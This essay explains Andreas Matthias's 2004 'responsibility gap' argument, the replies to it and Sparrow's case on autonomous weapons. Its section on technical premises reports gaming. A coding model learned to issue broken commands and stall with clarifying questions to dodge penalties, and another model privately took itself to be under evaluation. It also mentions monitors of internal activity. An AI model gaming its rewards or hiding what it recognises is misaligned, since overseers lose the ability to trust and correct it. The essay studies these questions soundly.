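# Andreas Matthias's "The Responsibility Gap" (2004): the argument, the replies, and its influence on debates about weapons and AI liability

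## What Matthias argued in 2004

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm that seems to call for blame, but no person can justly be blamed. The term comes from *The responsibility gap*, a nine-page paper that Andreas Matthias published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in September 2004, while he worked at the computing centre of the University of Kassel in Germany. Philosophers and lawyers have since used the idea in debates about autonomous weapons and liability for civilian AI. By April 2024 the publisher had counted 383 citations of the paper.

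"The Responsibility Gap" is about what Matthias calls learning automata, machines whose rules of action change through their own experience, often after they are already in use. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer (the person or firm that designs, programs and sells such a machine) or the operator (the person who puts it to use) can justly be held responsible for what it does. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. He leaves aside whether the machines are really intelligent and whether human beings have free will, because a society has to decide who is responsible for an accident whatever philosophers conclude on either point.

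### Control, knowledge and the operating manual

Causing a harm does not by itself make a person morally responsible for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect may not deserve blame. Philosophers usually add a control condition, that the person had enough control over what happened, and a knowledge condition, that they knew or should have known the relevant facts.

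The words "should have known" matter because ignorance may not excuse a person who is to blame for it. Another entry in the encyclopedia, *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), gives the example of John, a gym employee who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on the treadmill, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. He may well lose that excuse if he had thrown away, unread, the booklet that explained the button.

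Matthias takes his notion of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. According to the notes to the encyclopedia entry, they treated control and knowledge as distinct conditions in 1998, but Matthias combines them. In his sense, a person has control only if they know the particular facts around the action, can decide freely, and have suitable alternatives to choose from. Philosophers dispute the requirement for alternatives, but it matters little here. In his examples, the manufacturer lacks control mainly because it cannot foresee what the machine will do, so he relies mostly on the knowledge condition even where he writes "control".

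Matthias says that calling someone responsible can mean two things. It can mean that others may fairly ask her to explain her intentions and beliefs. It can also mean that she is a proper target of reactions such as resentment, gratitude, censure and praise, an idea he takes from P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson argued that these reactions respond to the attitude behind an act. You would not resent someone who injured you by accident as you would someone who did it out of contempt. When a learning machine harms someone, the people behind the machine may have had no such attitude towards the victim.

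Matthias uses the operating manual to explain how responsibility for an ordinary machine is customarily assigned. The manual lists how the machine will react to each action in normal use, so the operator can predict its behavior and handle it according to her own decisions. Control therefore passes from the manufacturer to the operator, and so does responsibility. By using the machine as the manual prescribes, she signals that she accepts this responsibility. If the machine then does something that is not on the list, it has a flaw, and responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

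The manual need not be written. For example, nearly everyone in a given society knows how to use a candle and what it does. An owner who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles do not normally explode and the owner had no way to control the explosion.

Matthias thinks nobody is at fault in some accidents, and society bears the loss through taxes or insurance. In his example, a NASA technician steers a Mars rover by radio through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole.

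This arrangement fails when a machine learns in use. The manufacturer writes the manual before use has shaped the machine's behaviour, so the manual cannot list everything the machine will do. When the machine does something unlisted, the operator could not have expected it. The manufacturer can reply that the machine has no flaw, since it was designed to change its behaviour.

### From coder to creator of software organisms

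Matthias supports this with a short history of programming techniques, in which the programmer loses control bit by bit.

Matthias begins with the programmer as a coder. She writes every statement herself in a language such as C, and she can inspect the machine's memory at any moment to see exactly what the program consists of. She can explain how it works, and an outsider can follow and check her explanation. Every error is hers, and she can find, isolate and repair it, so there is no responsibility gap at this stage.

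Matthias argues that programmers first lose some control with expert systems, which give advice in a narrow field such as diagnosing motor faults. The programmer writes down facts and rules, and a separate mechanism searches them for conclusions. She no longer dictates the order in which steps happen, and she may not know how the search runs. But she can still inspect and correct the facts and rules because they are stored as readable symbols, so Matthias regards the loss as small.

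An artificial neural network stores what it has learned as a large matrix of weights rather than as readable symbols. The weights are numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron acts on the next, and they shift gradually during training until the example inputs produce the desired outputs. The trainer does not have to be able to state the rule that the network learns, which is why networks do well at tasks like reading distorted print. But there is no catalogue of the learned material, so the programmer can only present test patterns and observe the outputs. She cannot look up what the network has stored or, more important in Matthias's view, see what is missing. He calls networks black boxes and compares testing them to the examinations people use to try to find out what is in one another's heads.

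A network that has finished training at least stays the same during testing. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. If it keeps learning in the place of use, any test result describes an earlier version of the system. Matthias imagines sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor tower. When a week-long conference on floor 34 changes the traffic, the control system adapts by keeping idle elevators there, and a week later it has to adapt back.

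Matthias also argues that a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Even where a mathematical proof shows that its performance will approach some optimum, it makes mistakes before it gets there, and its creator has to permit them because otherwise it could not improve. This breaks with the usual view of technology, on which an error in a machine is always an error that some person made. Matthias does not accept statistics as a substitute for prediction either. Knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance does not rule out errors, so he argues that it does not help answer who is responsible for them.

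Genetic methods imitate evolution. To find a way through a maze, a genetic algorithm starts with a large population of random sequences of "left" and "right", discards those that keep hitting walls, and recombines the rest until some sequence reaches the exit. The designer still decides what the symbols are and what they mean. In genetic programming, the program itself evolves. The designer no longer decides even the symbols and their meanings, and there is a layer of machine-written code between her and her product.

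Matthias turns last to autonomous agents, which move and act without supervision. They may move through data, as a search engine's crawler does, or through physical space, as space vehicles, missile targeting systems and robotic pets do. The programmer can no longer observe her product, and she may learn of a fault only long afterwards, when it is too late to step in.

Over this sequence, Matthias writes, the programmer's role changes "from coder to creator of software organisms". She gives up control partly to the machine and partly to the environment in which it learns, which includes more users and situations than anyone could foresee.

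Matthias's sequence of techniques is less of a progression than he suggests, because the techniques take away different kinds of control. A programmer may understand all of a web crawler's code and have lost only the ability to watch it run. An evolved program consists of statements that a person could in principle read, unlike a neural network's matrix of weights. Neural networks are hard to inspect, machines that learn in use are hard to predict, and distant machines are hard to correct. His argument is strongest for a machine that has all three features.

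### The argument step by step

Matthias ends with five numbered conclusions about the technology. Together with his starting point about control, they yield the following argument.

1. Nobody can justly hold a person responsible for what a machine does unless that person had enough control over its behaviour, which includes being able to foresee it.
2. The behaviour of a learning automaton depends on its experience in use as well as on its original program, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict it or check it for errors in advance.
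3. Machines that work in changing surroundings have to learn during operation, and therefore have to make mistakes during operation.
4. In a growing number of situations a human expert cannot supervise the machine, either in principle or for economic reasons.
5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler, fixed programs cannot do the same work.
6. Therefore machines will cause more and more harm for which nobody can justly hold the manufacturer or the operator responsible.

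Earlier in the paper, Matthias himself defines the responsibility gap as a growing class of machine actions for which the traditional ways of ascribing responsibility conflict with our sense of justice, because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

The premise about supervision rules out the obvious reply that somebody should watch the machine and answer for it. Sometimes the machine has information that the operator lacks, as with a car's navigation computer or radar-based flight control. In other cases, such as the control of a nuclear power plant, it handles too many variables too quickly for a person to follow. In either case, a human assigned to supervise the machine could not actually do so.

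Matthias gives the least support for his premise that society will not give the machines up. He lists planetary exploration, traffic control and automated medical diagnosis, and judges that most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone, but he cites no evidence of what citizens think. Much of his argument depends on this premise. If people could easily do without a learning machine, then anyone who used one would have controlled that choice, and might be responsible for the results on that ground. Philosophers call this indirect responsibility, and several of his critics start from it.

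Another weak point is how much a person must foresee to be blamed for a consequence. Philosophers disagree about this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some, including Michael Zimmerman, hold that the person must have believed their action could lead to an event of just that kind. Others hold that it is enough to have believed someone might be harmed. On the strict view, a manufacturer who knows only that its machine will make some mistakes does not know enough to be blamed for a particular one, so there is a responsibility gap. On the looser view, the manufacturer does know enough, and Matthias's argument has to rest on lack of control alone. Fischer, from whom Matthias borrowed his notion of control, later took the looser view in work with Neal Tognazzini.

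Matthias also doesn't make it quite clear what separates a responsibility gap from a plain accident. Nobody controlled the rover in the sandstorm either, and he accepts that society should share that loss. He never directly explains why society shouldn't do the same for every learning machine. He does write that the faulty behaviour belongs to the machine itself, not to its designer or operator, and that such cases are multiplying. He fears for the consistency of society's moral framework and for the foundation of liability in law. Perhaps he thinks a society can treat a few losses as bad luck, but not losses regularly caused by machines that people build and sell on purpose.

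Matthias dismisses a ban as unrealistic. He offers no remedy, writing only that moral practice and legislation must find some way to address the gap. A proposal about legal responsibility followed in later work.

### The technical premises in 2026

Some systems now learn from use more or less as Matthias expected. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, retrains the model on them, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. For an earlier model, which suggests code as the user types, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next round.

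Composer also picked up faults from this process. At first the developers discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it escape the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Nobody programmed these errors. They came from the learning itself, much as Matthias predicted. But the developers noticed both habits and changed the rewards, and they also test each version before releasing it. Training and use remain separate phases, if only hours apart, so the manufacturer can still inspect a new version and reject it, which the elevator company in Matthias's example could not do.

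Manufacturing gives some support to the claim that useful machines have to keep learning. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. A model that predicts maintenance needs there has to learn each new configuration without forgetting the old ones. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included other ways of updating a model. The result therefore bears on how best to keep a model current, but it does not show that the learning has to run on its own inside the working machine. In robotics, NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a system, still at the research stage, that adjusts to surprises while it plans, such as an object that weighs less than expected.

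Medicine, the field of one of Matthias's four example machines, has mostly avoided machines that keep learning in use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. Manufacturers can ask the agency to approve a plan of later changes in advance, but Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices it authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had such a plan. Regulators in China and Japan also tend to approve locked versions, which do not learn after sale, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* describes most medical AI now in use as effectively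 locked.

Matthias compared machines that learn in operation with simple programs that cannot do the job, and concluded that practically useful technology would have to learn while it works. He did not allow for a network that learns first and then stays fixed. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices under rules designed for devices that do not change in use, so in medicine, at least, society has kept using the machines mostly without letting them learn as they work.

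A system with fixed weights can still be unpredictable. Large language models generally keep the same weights between releases, but they encounter an open-ended range of situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who observed that creators and users go on discovering new capabilities, including harmful ones, years after training. This source of unpredictability differs from the one in the 2004 paper, and it excuses the manufacturer somewhat less. The manufacturer of a fixed model can at least test the same model its customers will get for as long as it likes, even though it cannot test everything they will ask of it.

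The claim that a neural network is a black box, whose contents people can learn only by watching its behaviour, is no longer true. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, agree that a model's internal activity, as raw numbers, is opaque to a human reader. They trained one model to translate that activity into text and a second to reconstruct the activity from the text. A good reconstruction suggests that the text preserved the information. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model took itself to be under evaluation but gave no sign of it in its output.

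Cammarata goes much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles", the unit he counts, have one main job, and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He offers this as a working hypothesis, and testingthewaters points out that nobody knows whether the techniques carry over to the leading laboratories' models, whose designs are not public. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) raise a more general concern in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which is that several standard methods yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

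Two large research groups have lowered their aims. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to understand networks fully to work that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so it is harder to tell from their outputs how they reasoned. Lindsey's team now works on monitors that inspect the models' internal activity directly.

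Engineers can read some of what a network has stored, but they cannot yet go through all of it and establish what is not there, as the coder of a C program could. Matthias thought this second limit was the more important half of his black-box claim, and it has held up better than the other half. But being able to read even part of a network already affects responsibility, because the knowledge condition covers what people should have known. A manufacturer that can look inside its model but does not is in much the same position as John with his unread booklet.

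## Four learning machines that cause harm, and who might answer for them

Matthias introduces the responsibility gap through four machines: a Mars vehicle, an elevator, a program that diagnoses lung cancer, and a robot dog. Each causes a loss or an injury that, he suggests, neither its manufacturer nor its operator controlled.

Matthias does not give a precise test for when such a harm leaves a gap. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, reports one that Johannes Himmelreich proposed in 2019: there is a gap when a "merely minimal agent" does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A minimal agent can pursue goals and act on its own, but it cannot respond to moral reasons. Floods and landslides leave no gap because they are not agents. One can therefore test Matthias's cases by imagining a person in the machine's place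 and asking whether that person would have been responsible.

### The Mars vehicle and the elevator

The Mars vehicle films the ground it crosses and stores each image with an estimate of how easy the crossing was. When it meets similar ground, it uses the estimate to decide whether to go around. The vehicle then falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can argue that the method was sound, since ground that is similar to cross usually looks similar, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars.

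If an astronaut had been driving instead, had judged the ground by what she had already crossed, and had driven into a hole that looked just like safe ground, few people would blame her. Matthias also excuses the technician who loses a rover in a sandstorm. So the learning vehicle probably fails Himmelreich's test, and its loss looks like an ordinary accident. An astronaut who drove into an obvious hole in good light would be to blame, but nothing in Matthias's description suggests that the vehicle made such a mistake.

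In the next case, an adaptive elevator leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a business meeting, and the delay costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings while in use, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented the delay.

The elevator case meets the test better, because a human attendant who ignored a passenger for half an hour would normally be responsible. It meets the test less well if the attendant was serving busier floors to keep the average wait down, since he would then have a decent reason. Matthias does not say whether the elevator was doing this.

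He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. But his own account of manuals makes the point hard to dismiss. If the manual warned that the elevator learns by trial and error and will occasionally strand someone, a building owner who installed it anyway would have accepted that risk, just as the owner of a candle accepts the risk of fire. If the manual contained no such warning, the manufacturer would be responsible for leaving it out, so in both cases someone made an earlier choice that they controlled.

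### The cancer classifier and the robot dog

The third machine looks for cancer cells in microscope images of needle biopsies. Matthias imagines it in poor rural areas that have no experienced pathologist to check its results. It reports uncertain cases as cancer, so it misses very few cancers but sometimes gives healthy people a cancer diagnosis, which can cause them great distress and expense. Matthias clears the programmer of blame because no machine is free of errors and this programmer shifted the errors toward false alarms, which are less dangerous than missed cancers. He adds in a footnote that society as a whole has chosen a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

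These are good reasons not to blame the programmer, but they have little to do with a loss of control. The programmer chose this kind of error. A pathologist working alone in a village might also call every doubtful sample cancer, and if that was a reasonable policy, her patients would have no grounds to blame her. The example would also work with a machine that doesn't keep learning in use. If society chose the risk, it could share the cost of the false alarms, as Matthias accepts for the rover in the sandstorm.

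The robot dog is based on AIBO, a toy that Sony had sold since 1999. AIBO could learn words and new ways of walking, for example on deep carpet. Matthias imagines an advanced version that learns that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a small child and injures him. Here he only asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, and why exactly, whether the parents are, since they switched the robot on, or whether nobody is, because nobody could have foreseen the accident.

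The robot dog passes the test most clearly, because an adult who ran through an apartment and knocked over a child would be responsible. But its manufacturer also has a weak defense. It let the robot change its own gait to improve its performance, apparently without any penalty for moving fast near people. Cursor's coding model picked up bad habits from its rewards in much the same way. The manufacturer only had to foresee that a robot free to change its gait might speed up, not that it would gallop, and a speed limit would have covered every fast gait.

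### Accidents and the sense of justice

Himmelreich's test depends on how people would judge a human in the machine's place, and Matthias likewise appeals to "our sense of justice". Da Silva builds such intuitions into his definition of a gap, which is a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign and the responsibility that should be assigned according to robust intuitions. When a storm destroys a house despite all reasonable precautions, the owner may want to blame someone, but nobody in this debate thinks that would be reasonable, so there is no gap.

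This lets Matthias distinguish a responsibility gap from an accident, but only if people want someone held responsible when a learning machine causes harm, and he offers no evidence that they do.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, tested part of this in two experiments with US residents recruited online. Each participant read eight short cases based on real defendants in Broward County, Florida, four involving an AI program and four a human judge. In one experiment, which 200 people completed attentively, the program or the human advised another judge, who always followed the advice. In the other, with 194 people, the program or the human made the bail decision alone. Participants then rated statements on a seven-point scale, for example that the program should justify its decision or be blamed.

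Participants blamed AI programs and humans about equally. Human advisers received 0.11 points more blame than AI advisers, and human decision-makers 0.03 points more. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants attributed much more authority to humans, by 0.75 points for advisers and 0.89 for decision-makers. For programs and humans alike, they agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify the decision. They gave their lowest ratings to blame and a duty to pay compensation.

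People blamed the program about as much as they blamed a judge, though they did not blame either very much. This gives Matthias some support, but Lima and colleagues asked only about the program or the judge, not about the program's manufacturer or the court that used it, so the results can't show whether people thought no one else could be blamed. The participants were also younger, better educated and much more liberal than the US population, and a study of some 200 people could have missed a real difference. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that their results partly conflict with earlier work on self-driving cars, where people blamed drivers more than cars when both made mistakes.

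### Fifty false alarms

Matthias's dismissal of statistics is only partly justified. Suppose a cancer classifier gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients, and a clinic uses it on 1,000 healthy people. The clinic should expect about 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 false alarms. If the errors are independent, the number will fall between about 36 and 64 in roughly 95% of such groups, and the chance of no false alarms is 0.95 to the power of 1,000, which is less than one in a billion billion. The clinic can therefore predict roughly how many false alarms there will be, but nobody can say in advance which patients will get one.

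Matthias is right that we cannot tell from the 5% who is responsible for any one of these false alarms. But the clinic knows that there will be harm, what kind, and roughly how much, even though it does not know which patients will be harmed. Someone who drops bricks from a bridge onto a busy road does not know which car he will hit, and nobody accepts that as an excuse. The clinic seems to meet even Zimmerman's strict standard of foresight, because it expects false alarms.

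So foreseeing the kind of harm is enough to make the clinic responsible for its decision to use the classifier, but not enough to make it blameworthy. Unlike the man on the bridge, the clinic has a good reason for what it does, and whether it deserves blame depends on how good that reason is and how it treats the fifty. For example, it could run a second test before telling anyone that they have cancer. If the second test had the same error rate and made its mistakes independently, only two or three of the fifty would still get a false alarm. In practice, though, the same odd-looking cells might well cause errors in both tests.

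Matthias's point is stronger for a classifier that keeps learning in use. The 5% figure would then describe an earlier version, and the real rate might have risen to 15% before anyone measured it again. The clinic would not know how much harm to expect, though it would know that its figure could go out of date.

### Indirect blame and control gaps

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that there are no responsibility gaps. Some harms are blameless, because the person behind them had a justification or an excuse, and for others somebody is indirectly to blame. A drunk driver may be in no state to avoid a crash, but while he was still sober he could have decided not to drive. The person indirectly to blame may instead be someone else, such as a person who sabotaged the car.

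This fits Matthias's examples well. The classifier's programmer has a justification, and the Mars vehicle's programmer has an excuse. The robot dog's manufacturer may be indirectly to blame for leaving out a speed limit.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also object to Himmelreich's test. They argue that a minimal agent cannot respond to moral reasons, so it makes more sense to compare it with a young child, whom nobody blames, than with an adult. On that comparison, even the robot dog leaves no responsibility gap. But when a toddler hurts another child, people usually ask who was supposed to be watching, so the comparison raises the question of indirect responsibility again.

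They go further and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define it as a case in which blame is fitting although no human being can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, but there can only be a reason to do what is possible. So if it is impossible to blame anyone, blame is not fitting. This argument works only against their own definition. Matthias's definition rests on our sense of justice, and people can, without contradiction, have a strong sense that someone ought to be to blame when nobody is.

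Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer to talk about control gaps. An artificial agent has a control gap when it has less control than it morally ought to have, which happens exactly when it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. On this view, the robot dog has a control gap if it can gallop around a small child, even if it never hits him. Its designers, its manufacturer and the regulators have a duty to close the gap, for example by limiting the dog's speed, giving the parents a way to stop it in time, or forbidding its use in homes with small children. If they do nothing, they are directly to blame for the control gap and indirectly for the injury.

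For a manufacturer this is more useful than Matthias's question, because it applies before anyone gets hurt. But it doesn't deal with a robot dog that is slow, padded and thoroughly tested, and still injures a child in a way nobody could have foreseen. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call this an accident, as when the sun dazzles a careful driver, while Matthias would presumably call it a responsibility gap. How much this matters depends on how often learning machines cause harm despite everyone behind them taking enough care. Matthias's own elevator and robot dog are poor evidence that it happens often, since in both cases somebody could have taken more care.

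In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp has since proposed separating the difficulty of finding out who is to blame from misalignments of control.

### Answers instead of blame

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, takes nearly the opposite view from Matthias. He argues that a great many people are responsible when AI causes harm. He is concerned with answerability, which means being open to a fair demand to explain and justify one's part in a harm. In his view a person is answerable, even if she is not at fault, when she caused or contributed to the harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

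His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child, though he was driving carefully and could not have prevented it. It would still be callous of him to dismiss the death as nothing to do with him. The child's parents can fairly ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and it was not enough.

Kiener explains this with an idea from John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when a person fails to act on it. The person should then do the next best thing. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. For the lorry driver, the next best thing includes answering the parents. Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive and that other philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker, for one, denies that the driver is answerable,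 because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgment.

If the lorry drives itself, the engineers, testers, safety consultants, regulators and users may all have contributed to the accident, and all of them had some duty to guard against it. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer's software makes a car speed up when it wrongly detects a break in the fog, and the owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well on wet roads. Neither would have caused the crash alone, but the engineer and the owner both owe the victims an answer. So much responsibility creates a practical problem, because victims cannot demand an answer from everybody, and it would be unfair to pick out a few.

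Kiener's view works well for the false alarms. The programmer and the clinic can explain to a frightened patient why the classifier errs on the side of caution, even if they cannot explain why it picked out her cells. Matthias can't easily dismiss this answer, because he too counts explaining one's intentions and beliefs as a form of responsibility. Kiener's step from the driver to the engineers is less convincing. It would be so callous of the driver to shrug surely in part because he was at the wheel. It is not obvious that someone who tested the lorry's sensors years earlier owes the parents the same thing. Kiener thinks a smaller contribution may weaken the obligation but does not remove it.

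Kiener argues that once people have a fair system for demanding answers, it is unclear why they would still need to blame anyone, unless the answers reveal that someone was at fault. The bail experiment partly fits this, since participants wanted a justification much more than they wanted to blame anyone. But the parents of an injured child may well want more than an explanation.

Daniel Tigard also denies that there is a gap, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's argument as follows. If responsibility for the harm can be traced to humans, there is no gap. If it cannot, and the machine cannot be responsible either, then demanding that someone be held responsible is a mistake, so there is still no gap. This second step is too quick, because a demand that nobody can meet may still be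 understandable and widely shared, and Matthias worries about what happens to a society with many such demands.

Tigard argues more convincingly that responsibility involves more than blame, so giving reasons can sometimes meet a demand that seemed to call for blame. But this helps only if the victim needs an explanation. As Da Silva points out, an explanation does not obviously help someone who needs redress.

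*Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, by Oimann and Tollon, connects these disagreements to an older dispute about how much reactive attitudes such as resentment matter to responsibility. Anyone who thinks these attitudes are central will probably find Kiener and Tigard's answers equally incomplete whether or not a machine is involved.

### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues that some are good when people face tragic choices, in which they must sacrifice one moral obligation to meet another. Suppose a doctor has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one. Whichever she chooses, she will have failed the other, and that may trouble her afterwards. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that nothing was really lost, by living with the burden, or by handing the decision to somebody else, who then has to live with it.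 A machine does not suffer from having chosen, so if it decides and nobody is responsible for the result, nobody has to bear the burden.

Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile, and his argument does little to make Matthias's own cases less troubling. No one faced a tragic choice when the robot dog ran into the child. The classifier comes closest, because missed cancers have to be weighed against false alarms. But its programmer weighed them when he decided how cautious it should be, and the machine only applies his decision. The same would be true of a triage program if its designers had decided how to weigh age against the chance of survival.

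Matthias replied to Danaher's proposal in 2023, arguing that letting an AI decide is even worse than letting dice decide (*This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, The Irish Times). Dice are at least random, he said, whereas an AI's decision rests on "a US or Chinese ideological foundation" and seems impartial only because people cannot see how it was made. This is a good objection to Danaher, but it also counts against Matthias's 2004 paper. If an AI's decisions reflect the values of the people and societies that produce it, then its manufacturer has more influence over them, and more responsibility for them, than the paper allowed.

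Matthias also told the newspaper that the gap was "widening into a responsibility abyss", but that AI was "not our main problem". He was more concerned about large companies that escape responsibility, and he mentioned Apple's €13 billion tax dispute and the chemical producer BASF. These cases differ from his four machines, where the problem was supposed to be that nobody has enough control over what the machine does. The companies in his 2023 examples have plenty of control, but nobody makes them answer for how they use it.

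## An autonomous weapon that kills surrendering soldiers

Matthias mentions missile targeting only in passing, in a list of machines that act without supervision. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow discusses autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. He asks who would be responsible if one of them did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it.

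In Sparrow's example, an aircraft directed by an AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signaled that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the attack is deliberate. The aircraft has not mistaken its target or its orders, and it knows what will follow. It also has reasons of a kind, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the attack would frighten other soldiers. None of this would justify the attack, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. The case therefore passes Himmelreich's test more clearly than any of Matthias's four machines.

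### Why someone has to be responsible

Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths, above all those of civilians. He treats this as a rule of *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory about how people may fight. He argues that killing enemies without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. And if nobody can identify who is responsible for war crimes, courts cannot prosecute anyone for them, which would be disastrous for the way armies fight.

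Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war will be nobody's responsibility, so the principle does not rule out every weapon that sometimes kills by accident. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, because nobody decides which people a mine will kill.

Requiring a person to approve every attack would solve the problem for a while. The US Army's Future Combat Systems project planned to have a "robot army" ready by 2012, and its manager assured Sparrow that the project would require this approval. Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement eventually. Air combat is becoming too fast for human decisions, and an enemy can jam the radio links between a weapon and its supervisor. Once one country has weapons that work without approval, the others will have a strong reason to copy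 it.

### Programmer, officer, machine

Sparrow would blame the programmers if they had been negligent. But if they had warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. More importantly, a weapon that learns may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

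His own example gives more reason to blame the programmers than he admits. In an endnote he explains that the aircraft's "reasons" may be just an observer's description of a calculation, and that programmers might well give such a weapon aims like preserving friendly forces and damaging enemy morale. If they did so without adding a rule against attacking people who have surrendered, they made much the same mistake as the maker of a robot dog with no speed limit. The law of war has long protected soldiers who surrender, so the programmers can hardly claim that the need for the rule was unforeseeable.

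Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a bombardment knows that shells may land off target, and is responsible if they kill people she did not mean to hit. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but he thinks it is unfair to hold the officer responsible once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because her orders then influence its actions but do not determine them.

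Sparrow argues that the machine itself could be responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. Destroying the aircraft would count as punishment only if its suffering could move us to pity and we would feel that we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. Its destruction in battle should then trouble us as much as a soldier's death, which defeats the purpose of sending a machine. Sparrow doubts that anyone will ever build such a machine.

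Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. A child can make many decisions, so a commander doesn't fully control what the child does, but the child doesn't understand killing well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects machines to stay in a similar position for the foreseeable future. An army could decide to blame the officer anyway, at the risk of punishing her for something she did not control. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer, and therefore unethical. He did not extend this conclusion to the weapons of 2007, which he thought were still comparable to other long-range weapons.

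### Unpredictability and choice

Matthias and Sparrow both excuse the people behind the machine for lack of control over it, but they explain that lack differently. For Matthias, nobody can foresee what the machine will do because it keeps learning. Sparrow also mentions learning, but on his account an officer would still be responsible for a weapon that was only unpredictable, as with artillery. The officer loses responsibility because the weapon makes its own choice. He points out that sending a child to assassinate a particular enemy might be more reliable than dropping a bomb from a great height, but the commander would still not control the child.

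This makes Sparrow's gap harder to close. Better testing might shrink a gap that came only from unpredictability, but his would remain even if the weapon hit the wrong people less often than artillery does. However, he never explains what it means for a machine to choose. He writes that the sense in which it "could" attack the wrong target "must remain somewhat mysterious", although this is supposed to relieve the officer of responsibility. It would be odd if she were fully responsible for a stray shell but not for the error of a more accurate weapon, when she decided to use both.

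Sparrow also goes further than Matthias by concluding that armies should do without autonomous weapons. Matthias thinks society will not give up learning machines, and he leaves the remedy to others. Sparrow's conclusion relies on the principle that it is wrong to wage war unless someone can be held responsible for the deaths. Matthias has no similar principle in the 2004 paper for the machines he discusses, such as an elevator that causes delays.

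### How the two papers became one argument

Later philosophers often present the two papers as a single line of argument. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write that Matthias's formulation has been influential, especially in debates about autonomous weapons, citing Sparrow's paper and a 2015 Human Rights Watch report, *Mind the Gap*.

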